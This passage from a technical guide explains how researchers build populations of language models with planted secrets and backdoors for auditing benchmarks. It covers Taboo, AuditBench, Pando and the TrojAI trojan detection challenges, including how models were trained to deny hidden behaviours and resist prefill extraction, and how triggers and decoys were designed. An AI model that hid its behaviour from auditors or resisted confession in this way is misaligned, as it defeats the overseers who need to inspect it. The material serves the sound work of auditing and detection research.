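The builder can also write the parts of a secret by hand and combine them at random. Szablewski and colleagues divide each quirk into a trigger and a reaction, which is what the model does when the trigger appears. Thirty triggers and 30 reactions would give 900 quirks to draw from. Some would be silly, and the builder should remove those before the draw.

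### Strata and crossings

A small random draw can be lopsided. Eight words drawn from a list that is half abstract will include two or fewer abstract words about one time in seven. Stratified drawing avoids this by dividing the pool into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each.

Secret words can usefully be divided by whether they are common or rare, one token or several, and concrete or abstract. These divisions make eight strata, and drawing three words from each would give 24 variants. The number of tokens can favour one elicitation method over another. Cywiński and colleagues noted in May 2025 that the logit lens is well suited to one-token words like theirs, and they left longer and more abstract secrets to future work.

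If designers draw equal numbers of secrets from strata of different sizes, they should weight the results by each stratum's share of the pool. If abstract words make up 10% of the pool but half of the variants, their results should count for 10% of the average. Designers can also include rare, serious behaviours in a random design by putting them in their own stratum, drawing heavily from it, and weighting the results down when estimating the overall average.

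Pando groups its models by the number of attributes in the rule, from one to four, with 20 models for each number in every setting. The best gradient method beat the language model with only the ten examples by about two points on one-attribute rules, by more than six on rules with two or three attributes, and by less than four on rules with four. Almost every method does well on one-attribute rules because they are so easy, and no method does much better than a coin flip on the hardest rules. A population with only the easiest rules would therefore have shown little advantage for the gradient method.

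Crossing means training the same secret under several conditions. Bersia and Gaintseva did this with their Taboo models, using the same four kinds of training for every secret word. Crossing is useful because conditions can interact. Szablewski and colleagues found that the ranking of training methods, from easiest to hardest to interpret, often changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. A study that compared training methods on only one quirk could therefore easily reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for another. Training can also have a large effect overall. Averaged over tools, AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on models trained with the easiest combination of methods and 22% of runs on models trained with the hardest.

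But every added condition uses up variants that could have had new secrets. The table shows four ways to use 24.

| Design | Secrets | Base models | Training methods | Seeds | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variant per secret | 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The average over the pool for one recipe |
| Secrets crossed with seeds | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | How much of the variation is training luck |
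| Secrets crossed with methods | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Whether the training method changes the results |
| Everything crossed | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | How all the factors interact, for three secrets |

The first design is usually best for estimating how well a method finds new secrets. The last has 24 models but only three secrets, as few as the October Taboo study, so it is less thorough than it looks. A sensible compromise is to give most secrets one variant each and retrain a handful with a second seed or method.

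Researchers can also cross rules with training methods after a population is published. Wang and colleagues took 80 of Pando's models, 20 for each number of attributes, and trained new models on the same rules with a different method. Each rule then appeared once under each method, so differences in difficulty between rules largely cancelled out. The logit lens improved most on the rules where retraining had best restored the model's general abilities. The researchers could not have made this comparison rule by rule if they had drawn new rules for the second set.

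### Words, triggers and side constraints

**Words** leak through hints and related forms. When Cywiński and colleagues generated conversations for the "moon" model in May, they discarded any that contained "moon" or "moons". A word like "sun" would need a much longer list, including "sunny", "sunrise", "sunset" and "Sunday". Hints are harder to control. In October, the auditor guessed the word from an ordinary reply alone 42% of the time, compared with about 1% from a reply to a direct demand. Words with one famous association probably leak fastest. A builder could measure this before training by asking an ordinary model for hints about every word in the pool and seeing how often another model guesses correctly. The builder should apply any cutoff to the whole pool before the draw.

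**Triggers** are in nearly unlimited supply. An ordered phrase of three words from a list of 1,000 has a billion possible values, so blind guessing is hopeless. The trojan detection challenges also used random trigger patterns. But answers are hard to mark, because an investigator may find the reaction without the trigger, or find a similar phrase that also sets it off. The referee needs to say in advance which of these counts.

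A trigger leaks when a model shows the reaction without the trigger. In the models Szablewski and colleagues trained, this happened in 0.14% of replies on average and 1% at most. When they put the quirk in the prompt as an instruction instead of training it in, the leak rate reached 12.5%.

This kind of leak is easiest to check for when the builder can remove the trigger from a text without changing anything else. Wang and colleagues did this with pairs of medical questions that differ only in whether the patient has the relevant feature. A well-trained model often gives the biased answer when the feature is present and rarely gives it when the feature is absent. A patient's gender is easy to swap this way, but removing a military context changes the subject of the whole conversation. The comparison also needs an unbiased model as a control, because rheumatoid arthritis really is more common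 in women and that model may lean the same way.

**Side constraints** are revealed when the model follows them. Answering an English question in Polish reveals the instruction in one reply, while a rule about the exact number of sentences may take several replies to notice. A pool that mixes the two will have very uneven difficulty, so the type of instruction is a natural stratum. The October study's training data already falls into three types: language, structure and syntax.

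Templates can remove the other weakness here, similarity marking. A builder could draw from forms such as "reply in language X", "use exactly N sentences" or "begin every sentence with word W", with long lists of values for X and W. A short program could then check whether the model obeys and whether the investigator's guess is correct. Guesses at N would need their own limit, because an investigator with five guesses could try every number from one to five.

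## Training the variants and deciding which to admit

After the draw, the builder has a list of secrets and has to turn each one into a model. For a single variant, this takes six steps:

1. Generate training data from a template with the secret filled in.
2. Check the data with a program or a second language model.
3. Fine-tune the base model on the data.
4. Train the model against confession, so that it does not give up the secret when someone asks for it.
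5. Test whether the model uses the secret, denies it and otherwise behaves normally.
6. Admit or reject the variant.

One script should run all six steps for every secret in the population, with the same settings. Choosing those settings using a few practice secrets from outside the draw is safer than adjusting them by hand whenever a word turns out badly. Clean controls go through the same script.

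### Two recipes

Cywiński and colleagues used the simpler recipe for their October 2025 Taboo models. For each word, a stronger language model writes 300 sample conversations of the game. A validator then checks that the hints are good enough to identify the word. The check keeps vague hints out of the training data, but it probably makes the word easier to guess from the finished model's hints.

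The team adds 150 adversarial samples in which the user tries to extract the word and the assistant declines and offers a hint instead. The user might call the request mandatory, for example, or ask the model to imagine that there is no game. The rest of the training data is ordinary chat from Alpaca, a public dataset, with ten times as many turns as the Taboo conversations. The model trains on the whole mixture at once, and a single H100 GPU is enough.

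The user-gender models show why the recipe needs a trial run. Their training data had 500 questions that depend on the user's gender and 150 refusals to state it. The trained model often confused "my gender" with "your gender", so the team added 75 samples in which the assistant says it is an AI and has no gender.

AuditBench's recipe is larger and has two stages. Its template is a prompt with a slot for a description of the behaviour. In the first stage, Sheshadri and colleagues taught the behaviour in one of two ways:

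- **Demonstrations.** A version of Claude Sonnet plays the fictional assistant PRISM-4 with the behaviour, while another Claude model invents scenarios and talks to it. The scenarios include borderline cases where the behaviour should not appear. Each model trains on 3,000 of these conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents.** Claude Opus 4.1 writes a fictional account of researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4, with about ten key facts, and a smaller model expands it into 40,000 documents. The target model sees only descriptions of the behaviour in this stage, yet it starts to behave as described when its prompt calls it PRISM-4.

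All the document-trained models still confessed often at this point, so a second stage trains them to hide the behaviour. One language model tries many tricks to make Claude, still playing PRISM-4, admit to the behaviour, and another rewrites the confessions so that they reveal nothing. The target is then trained either on the rewritten replies alone, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Both methods include 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour so that the model does not lose it while learning to hide it. KTO produced fewer confessions than SFT.

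| | Taboo, October 2025 | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Data that teaches the secret | 300 conversations | 3,000 demonstrations or 40,000 documents |
| Ordinary chat | Ten times as many turns | 3,000 conversations, with demonstrations only |
| Training against confession | 150 samples in the same mixture | A separate stage, by SFT or KTO |
| Adapter | One, of rank 16 | Two, added together; the first has rank 64 |
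| Passes through the data | 3 | 1 in the first stage |

(An adapter's rank sets how many weights it has.)

Training models not to confess partly determines which elicitation methods work on them. In AuditBench, the model that sought confessions during training used prefilled answers in half of its attempts, so the targets learned to resist prefilling. An investigator with a simple prefilling tool then succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than one without it. The user-gender models learned only to refuse questions, and prefilling uncovered the gender 95% of the time. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and AuditBench's targets were still vulnerable when a helper model wrote many prefills at once, which raised success to 52%. Still, when a builder trains models against a particular attack, that attack's poor results mostly reflect the training.

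### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning on data about a single subject can leave traces in a model's activations that have little to do with keeping a secret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found these traces using ordinary text unrelated to the training. They ran 10,000 passages through a fine-tuned model and its base model, subtracted one model's activations from the other's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences.

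They then read the average difference in two ways. They translated it into words, much as the logit lens does, and they added it to the model's activations during text generation, which made the text more like the training data. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary". Under the second, the model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke.

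The team tested 33 models, including six Taboo models, and gave these readings to an investigator agent. With five further questions to the model, the agent identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent identified details of the training for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%. The Taboo models were an exception, because they play their game with any user and the chat-only agent also did well on them.

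Minder and colleagues think the mark is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can do slightly better on all of them by leaning toward baking all the time, and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so elsewhere. To test this, they removed the lean and measured how well the model predicted text. If *d* is the average difference, the matrix *P* = *dd*ᵀ/‖*d*‖² picks out the part of an activation that lies along *d*. They replaced each activation *h* of the fine-tuned model with

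*P h*(base) + (*I* − *P*) *h*(fine-tuned),

which restores the base model's value along *d* and leaves everything else alone. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation requires. The third became slightly worse, but about as much as when the team replaced a random direction.

A white-box method can score well on a benchmark by reading this mark, but a model that picked up its secret during broad training might not have it. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after ordinary chat training. In an earlier draft of the October paper, Cywiński and colleagues did not mix in ordinary chat, and they later wrote that leaving it out made white-box methods unrealistically effective on Taboo. Scores from that draft are therefore not comparable with later ones.

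### Does ordinary chat fix it?

Minder and colleagues diluted the training data by adding up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about the false facts. Even 4,000 samples noticeably weakened the traces. With 40,000 samples, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the general subject. Dilution also weakened the secret. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding just 4,000 samples reduced the traces to the base model's level, but training also instilled the false facts less firmly. This loss was smaller in the other two models.

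Later results are less encouraging. Szablewski and colleagues compared models trained only on quirk data with models trained on equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data. Mixing made the quirk harder for an activation oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about equally hard in four. They had adjusted the training so that both versions showed the quirk about equally often, which Minder and colleagues had not done. Mixing may therefore have helped in the earlier study partly because it weakened the secrets. The two teams also used different models and training methods, so this is only a partial explanation.

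Mixing can also introduce a detectable trace. Wang and colleagues added chat data to their models with medical biases, and in all six comparisons this made it easier for a language-model judge to tell the fine-tuned model's reasoning from the base model's. The models had picked up the style of the chat data. For example, 11% of their reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the base model. The unmixed versions already had almost no readable trace in their activations, so mixing wasn't needed to remove one. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing unless there is another reason to do it.

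The sensible course is to measure the trace on a practice variant first. If the first few tokens of unrelated text reveal the secret, the builder should add ordinary chat and then check that the secret has survived. If they don't, chat data is a cost without a benefit. A builder who needs less damage or a harder test has three other options:

**Training on preferences.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other, whereas SFT trains it to copy a given answer. In Wang and colleagues' medical models, DPO preserved more of the base model's abilities than SFT did for all three biases, especially its medical knowledge.

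**Shrinking the adapter.** A weighted average of the base and fine-tuned weights is (1 − *q*)*W* + *q*(*W* + Δ) = *W* + *q*Δ, where *W* is the base model and Δ is what fine-tuning added. For a LoRA adapter, this means multiplying the adapter by *q*, with no further training. In the example Wang and colleagues plot, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at full strength, but at 0.6 and below it was too weak to pass their test. General abilities recovered steadily as *q* fell. In a population, every variant should get the same *q*.

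**Distillation** trains a clean model (the student) on the replies of a model that already has the behaviour (the teacher). Szablewski and colleagues did this with teachers and students built on different base models. Activation oracles found the behaviour in the students 16% of the time, compared with 41% for models trained directly, possibly because the students trained on their teachers' fairly natural replies rather than on the artificial training data.

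### Variants that share a base model

Nearly every population of language models with secrets starts from one base model, because training a 9-billion-parameter model from scratch for each secret word would be impractical. This makes the variants easy to tell apart by their weights. If the base model has weights *W*, one variant has weights *W* + Δ₁ and another has *W* + Δ₂. Subtracting one from the other cancels *W* and leaves only the difference between their fine-tuning changes, Δ₁ − Δ₂.

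The weights of two models trained from scratch do not cancel in this way. Each model starts from its own random weights, and training leads it to a different solution. Even when two networks do the same job, corresponding neurons can be in different positions. Almost all of the difference between their weights is therefore unrelated to the secret.

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, held challenges in detecting trojans. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that models fine-tuned from one source probably end up with similar weights, so a detector can inspect the small change from the source for anything odd. Detectors that analyse weights couldn't do this with models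 trained from scratch, but methods that try to reconstruct the trigger worked better on those models.

TrojAI therefore trained models from scratch wherever it could. It fine-tuned some object-detection models and all its large language models, because training them from scratch would have taken too much computation.

The builder of a Taboo population has the same problem and can only reduce it. Clean controls need the same adapter size, amount of data and number of training steps as the other variants, or a detector could identify them by the size of the change. The rules should also specify whether investigators may use the base model. Szablewski and colleagues found that their strongest results generally depended on comparing a model with its base, but many real frontier models have no natural counterpart for that comparison.

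Publishing an adapter as a separate file shows investigators how the variant's weights differ from the base model's. Merging the adapter into the full weights hides very little, since anyone can download Gemma and subtract its weights. To prevent this comparison, the referee has to keep the variant's weights private and run the investigators' code itself, or start from a base model that is not public.

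### Admission tests

A training script can finish without an error and still produce a model that is useless for the benchmark. Four tests cover most of the ways this can happen.

To check that each Taboo model uses its secret word, Cywiński and colleagues asked it to think of any word and give an obvious hint for it. A model that has learned "gold" should keep choosing gold. GPT-4 rated how clearly each of 1,000 hints pointed to the secret word, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team ran the same test on the base model, which should score near zero, and on the base model with the word in its prompt, which gives a rough upper limit. The trained models came close to that limit. A builder could admit only variants that cover, say, 80% of the distance between the two base-model scores.

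For AuditBench, a language model writes 50 scenarios that should bring out the behaviour, and another grades the replies. Checking is easiest in Pando, because each model makes yes-or-no decisions by a known rule. Zhong and colleagues trained every model on 100,000 examples and kept those that followed their rule in more than 95% of validation cases.

**The model denies its secret.** Sheshadri and colleagues test each model with 50 new prompts and prefilled answers and count how often it admits to its behaviour. This test is only useful alongside the first test, because a model that never learned its secret would pass it perfectly.

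**General ability is intact.** A LessWrong post, *your model organisms might be fried*, reports that existing model organisms follow instructions much less well than their base models and have less coherent preferences. Some also have broken reasoning or recite their training data unprompted. Builders often miss these problems because they don't check for them. Of eleven earlier works reviewed by Wang and colleagues, all measured the planted behaviour, but none fully reported general chat ability.

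They then tested 80 of Pando's models and found that chat quality had fallen to 86% of the base model's. Training on one-word answers had also affected what the models could say about themselves. One model gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision. An investigator who relies on asking questions would do badly on such a model, for reasons unrelated to how well it keeps a secret.

Damage can affect white-box methods too. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. But for one of the medical biases, Wang and colleagues found that a related method revealed less in models with better chat ability. These are only correlations, and they have opposite signs, so a builder can't correct for damage afterwards. It is better to set a minimum score in advance, such as 95% of the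 base model's score on an instruction-following test.

**The controls are clean.** Controls should go through the same test of secret use as the other variants. If a control for a Taboo population keeps hinting at "river", it has acquired a secret by accident. Controls also need to be as competent as the other variants. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major issue throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had responded to ordinary classification errors. A badly trained model and a trojaned one can look very similar, so the programme tried to make all its models as accurate as possible.

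The thresholds that builders have published vary a good deal:

| Population | The secret must work | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Pando | Over 95% of validation decisions follow the rule | None stated |
| TrojAI, question answering, August 2023 | F1 score above 0.75 with the trigger | F1 score above 0.75 without it |
| TrojAI, language models, April 2024 | Attack success rate above 95% for every trigger | Above 38% on MMLU |

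An F1 score measures how closely an answer matches the expected one. When the trigger is present, the expected answer is the trojan's intended output. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan's behaviour appears. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so 38% is not much above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Faults that get past the builder

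A basic error can survive in a large population of models built automatically. The training set for Round 1 of TrojAI, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, contained 1,000 image classifiers, half of them labelled as poisoned. Four of the models with that label contained no trigger because of a bug in the code that inserted the triggers. NIST listed the four models by identification number and told people not to use them.

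Four mislabelled models in 500 have little effect on scoring. TrojAI came to use AUROC as its main measure, which is the probability that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A flawless detector could not tell the four mislabelled models from clean ones, so its AUROC on this set would be about (496 + 4 × 0.5)/500 = 0.996. But in a population of 20 Taboo models, a single wrong label would lower a flawless investigator's score by five percentage points.

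Testing whether the attack succeeds on each model would normally catch such a fault. But if the same code prepares the training data and the test inputs, one bug can corrupt both, so the test should use separately written code.

A subtler bug in AuditBench taught some models to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed it only when they had a language model search 11,060 transcripts of completed audits for anything odd apart from the planted behaviours. The problem appeared in about 20% of the transcripts they checked for it, almost always from models trained with KTO. On average, 11% of the training pairs in the KTO datasets had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. In a test of the worst-affected model, 66% of replies had the fault before retraining. Afterwards, 0.6% were flagged, all of them false alarms.

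Tests of behaviour and confession are not designed to find a problem like this. After retraining, the team added wider checks on three of the models. The three models kept 95.4% of the base model's performance on four tests of instruction-following, though they sometimes invented facts or went off topic. Reading a few dozen random training samples before the first run would have taken less work and, with one sample in nine wrong, would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

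### How admission changes what the benchmark measures

Any admission rule removes some secrets from the population, and the ones it removes are unlikely to be typical. Suppose that 20% of words fail the test of secret use because the models learn them only weakly. If a method finds 60% of the admitted words but would find only 30% of the rejected ones, its benchmark score would be 60%, but its average over the whole pool would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%.

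The denial test probably has the opposite effect. Models that confess are easy to audit, so rejecting them makes the population harder to audit than the pool.

TrojAI's builders kept the models they rejected, which gives a rare chance to see how much the admission criteria matter. The leftovers from NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* include extras as well as models that failed the criteria for accuracy or attack success. Reese and colleagues describe two experiments that reran existing detectors on leftovers with good general performance but trojans too weak for the official rounds.

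The first test used question-answering models from the August 2023 round. The official rule required an F1 score above 0.75 with the trigger present, while most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators reran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 and measured how well each separated the models with these weak trojans from the round's original clean models. The trojans were far weaker, but the median loss in AUROC was less than 0.05.

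The second used language models from the April 2024 round, which officially required an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. Four teams had a detector with a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test set. The evaluators ran these detectors on 12 rejected models in which every trigger fell short of 95%. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing.

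The official test set and the set of rejected models each had only 12 language models. A perfect score on the official set was therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and the rejected set was too small to rank the four detectors confidently. Still, a fall from a perfect score to chance is too large to attribute to sampling error. The four detectors looked identical on the official leaderboard, but at least one of them depended on the trojans being strong.

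By contrast, the question-answering trojans missed their threshold by a wide margin and remained detectable, so weakness alone doesn't make a trojan hard to find. A builder can't tell from the threshold how much the admission rule inflates a method's measured performance, and can only find out by running the method on some of the rejected variants.

Weak trojans matter beyond benchmark design because they can be a real threat. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker may be content with a trigger that works occasionally if the model has many users or the attacker can try many times. Similarly, a model that acts on a secret only sometimes still has a secret.

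A few rules limit the bias. The builder should fix the thresholds before training the variants, and should never reject a variant because a particular elicitation method succeeded or failed on it. If a secret fails, the builder should first train it again, up to a set number of attempts, because drawing a replacement word would gradually fill the population with words that are easy to learn. Each new attempt should use freshly written data, since reordering the same data may not change much. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained their cake-baking models with two other data orders, the strength of the quirk and the ease of finding it stayed almost the same in nearly every case.

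Some secrets will fail every time. The builder should report how many failed this way and which strata they came from, and describe the main score as an average over secrets that the recipe can teach. Variants that hold their secrets weakly but otherwise work normally can form a separate set with its own score.

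## How trojan detection challenges built thousands of models

Pando has 720 models, which is large for a population of language models with planted secrets, but researchers who study trojans have trained many times more. They need this many models because many trojan detectors are classifiers trained on hundreds of networks labelled "trojaned" or "clean". The classifier learns which patterns in the networks' weights or outputs distinguish the two groups.

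Two such collections of image classifiers existed by 2020. One was used for a detector called Universal Litmus Patterns and has 3,600 models with a single architecture (the layout of a network's layers). Each trigger makes the model mistake one class of image for one other class. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) sought more variety and trained Odysseus, a collection of 3,460 models, about half of them clean. They used 47 trigger patterns as well as colour filters. Some triggers make the model put every image in the same wrong class, others make it put each class in a different wrong one, and some do a mixture of both.

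TrojAI is much larger. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. It focused on organisations that buy or download a finished model and can't inspect its training data. NIST and other evaluators built the models, research teams under contract wrote the detectors, and a public leaderboard let outsiders compete.

Reese and colleagues counted 19,264 models that the evaluators made for the programme's rounds, about half of them trojaned, plus 28,235 leftover models. The list of leftovers covers only ten rounds and includes no large language models, so the full total is higher.

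More than half of the leftover models (15,464) come from a March 2021 round whose models judge whether a text is positive or negative. That round also had the most official models (2,664), making it the largest in the programme. Reese and colleagues left it out of their later analysis because teams solved it immediately and some of its "clean" models turned out to be poisoned.

### How NIST built a round of image classifiers

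For the round of June 2020, the evaluators assembled each training image from parts: an invented traffic sign, a photograph of a road and, in some images, a coloured polygon on the sign as the trigger. Building the round took roughly six steps:

1. Choose which settings to study and what values they can take.
2. Draw the settings for each model, including the trigger's shape and colour if the model will have a trojan.
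3. Generate training images, varying the weather, viewing angle and position of the sign.
4. For trojaned models, add the trigger to some images and change their labels to the class that the attacker wants.
5. Train the model and check that it classifies more than 99% of ordinary images correctly.
6. Save the settings in a file and put the model in the train, test or holdout set.

The source class is the class of images that a trigger affects, and the target class is the wrong label the model then gives them. For example, a trigger might make the model label stop signs (the source) as speed limit signs (the target).

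In NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the evaluators controlled the architecture, the size of the trigger and the share of training images with the trigger, which means that they fixed the values in advance and spread the models across them. They varied the trigger's size at random around two values, 6% and 20% of the sign's area, so that they could compare small triggers with large ones without making all the small ones the same size. They drew the polygon's colour and number of sides at random and recorded them, but did not balance the models across these.

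None of the three controlled settings was strongly related to how well detectors did. For the next round, NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the evaluators controlled three different settings: the number of sign classes, the type of trigger, and whether the trigger affected one class, two classes or all of them. They also widened the range of nearly every other setting.

| | June 2020 | August 2020 |
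|---|---|---|
| Models for training, test and holdout | 1,000, 100 and 100 | 1,104, 144 and 144 |
| Architectures | 3 | 22 |
| Sign classes per model | 5 | 5 to 25 |
| Trigger | Polygon | Polygon or one of five photo filters |
| Share of target-class images with the trigger | Around 10% or 50% | 1% to 50% |

Later rounds showed the difference between controlling a setting and only recording it. In the image round of February 2021, the evaluators recorded how often fog and rain appeared in each model's training images, but few models had much of either. The weather seemed to affect detectors, but nobody could say how. In September 2022 the evaluators controlled both settings and found a small effect. Detectors classified about 87% of models correctly when fog was rare and 84% when it was more common.

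Some findings reversed between rounds. Trojans were harder to detect in less accurate models in February 2021, but in more accurate models in September 2022. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors, the models or the balance of the data could explain such differences. A result about which trojans are hard to detect may therefore apply only to one round and the detectors used at the time.

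Training more models would help only up to a point, because there are too many combinations of settings to cover. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they studied in the February 2021 round allow about 900 million different models, of which they analysed around 300. Even a simple image classifier took five to ten hours to train on an A100 GPU. Evaluators can therefore balance only a few chosen settings and have to draw the rest at random.

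### Conditions and decoys

Early triggers were simple, but the evaluators made later ones subtler. NIST's *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020) announced that a model could now have several triggers and that a trigger could have conditions. Over the whole programme, the evaluators put up to four triggers in one model. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, others only in one part of the image, and others only in the right colour.

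A trigger that should work only under a certain condition requires decoys in the training data. Suppose a red polygon should make the model label stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on other signs. If the polygon appears only on stop signs in training, the model may learn to label any sign with a red polygon as a speed limit sign. The evaluators therefore also put triggers on signs of other classes and left those labels correct, so that the model had to learn the combination of sign and trigger.

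They added photo filters as triggers to challenge detectors that look for a small patch, since a filter changes the whole image, for example by giving it a sepia tone. By September 2022, filters no longer made detection harder. Detectors did more than 20% worse on trojaned models without a filter trigger, and Reese and colleagues concluded that small local changes evade detection better.

For text, the evaluators inserted a word or short phrase somewhere in the input. Random words rarely occur by accident but look odd to a reader, while common phrases are less noticeable but may set off the trojan unintentionally.

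The first round with large language models, in April 2024, used fixed pairs of phrases, with the model trained to answer each trigger with a set response. A serious weakness was that the model also learned to complete the triggers themselves. It had seen one trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", so often during fine-tuning that it completed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer" every time.

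A detector called BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, exploited the same weakness in the responses. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of the trojan's response, adding it to many harmless prompts and letting the model continue. If the model continues with nearly the same words and high confidence whatever the prompt was, those words are probably the trojan's response. BAIT doesn't need to find the trigger, and it perfectly separated the trojaned and clean models in the round's test set.

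The evaluators later trained models to respond with a kind of behaviour instead of a fixed sentence. One such model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a made-up product related to it. The advertisements were often new, so a search for one memorised sentence would probably miss them.

For the April 2024 round, the evaluators trained 209 models, varying where the response appeared in the training text, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and several other settings. These settings allow 320 combinations, not counting the choice of trigger and response phrases. In a later study of 40 of the models, researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from a model's activations whether its trojan was active. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.998 when the response came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865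 when it could come anywhere later in the text. No other training setting was nearly as strongly related to the result. The probes learned from examples that contained the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have, so these figures measure how clearly the trojan shows up inside the model, not how easily someone could discover it.

### From 1,200 models to 24

TrojAI's rounds covered a wide range of tasks, including detecting malware and steering an agent through a simple grid world, where a trojaned agent heads into lava when the trigger appears. The table shows nine of the programme's 27 datasets. The last column gives the average storage per model.

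| Round | Task | Train | Test | Holdout | Total | Storage | Per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 | 123 GB | 103 MB |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 | 504 | 2,664 | 35 GB | 13 MB |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 48 | 480 | 480 | 1,008 | 19 GB | 19 MB |
| September 2021 | Answering questions from a text | 120 | 360 | 360 | 840 | 273 GB | 325 MB |
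| December 2022 | Malware in PDF files | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 | 0.06 GB | 0.2 MB |
| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 121 | 185 | 180 | 486 | 143 GB | 295 MB |
| July 2023 | Crossing a grid with lava | 238 | 238 | 238 | 714 | 0.2 GB | 0.3 MB |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | None | 24 | 305 GB | 12,700 MB |
| October 2024 | Language models that follow instructions | 11 | 136 | None | 147 | 318 GB | 2,200 MB |

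The first language-model round had 24 models, one-fiftieth as many as the first image round, but took up two and a half times as much storage. At 12.7 GB each, 1,200 such models would need about 15 TB, nearly five times as much as everything TrojAI released. The 147 models in the October 2024 round took up about as much storage as those 24, probably because many were smaller or stored as adapters.

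The April 2024 training set may have been smaller than the table shows. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists two training models, both poisoned, and refers teams to Hugging Face, a public model library, for clean examples. Two models are enough to check that a team's software runs, but not to train a classifier.

The train set was public and labelled, so teams could develop their detectors on it. The evaluators kept the test set on their own server, ran the teams' programs there and published the scores. They also withheld the holdout set, to check whether a detector had overfitted to the test set.

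Over time, the evaluators deliberately made the training sets smaller. In the clearest case, the two sentiment rounds of 2021, the training set shrank from 1,656 models to 48 within a month, while the test set stayed at about 500. The evaluators wanted detectors that would still work when a defender had few examples, and some later rounds provided only one clean model and one poisoned one. This is a sensible way to divide a population when models are expensive, because adding a model to the test set makes the final score more precise, while adding one to the training set mostly helps detectors that need many examples.

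### Why the main score changed

Each detector gives a probability, *p*, that a model has a trojan. TrojAI's original main score was cross-entropy, which for one model is −ln *p* if the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean. The evaluators averaged this over all models, and lower was better. A detector that always gives 0.5 scores 0.693. To complete the first image round, a team had to score below 0.3465, half that score, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). A detector that gave the right answer a probability of 0.71 every time would narrowly pass.

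Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model is clean, the loss is 2.3 for giving it a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, 6.9 for 0.999, and infinite for 1. Yet a buyer who rejects every model scored above 0.5 would wrongly reject the clean model in all three cases. Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities, for example by never going above 0.95, and spent a good deal of time adjusting them instead of finding trojans.

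The programme therefore switched to AUROC, which depends only on whether trojaned models get higher scores than clean ones. Results from the final report show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Detector | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Indiana University team, images, August 2020 | 0.71 | 6.19 |
| SRI team, network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
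| Purdue team, images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Purdue team, language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Two detectors ranked models equally well, but one had a cross-entropy more than nine times as high. A detector can get a cross-entropy like 6.19 if, for example, it is wrong about 30% of the models and gives the correct answer a probability of one in a billion each time. The Purdue detectors in the last two rows have almost the same cross-entropy, although only one separated the models perfectly.

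AUROC also has a drawback, because it only measures how well a detector ranks models against each other. Somebody with a single suspicious model has nothing to rank it against and needs to know what score indicates a trojan. A detector can have a perfect AUROC and still give every model, clean or trojaned, a probability above 0.9. AUROC makes sense as the main score, which is how TrojAI eventually used it, but a benchmark should also report how often a detector is right at a threshold that its authors chose beforehand.

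### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The task in TrojAI was mostly to detect whether a model had a trojan. A 2022 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference also included identifying what the trojan was. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained 8,000 networks for the competition, which take up just over 60 GB in total (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023).

| Task | Train | Validation | Test | Total |
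|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a network has a trojan | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Name the target label | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
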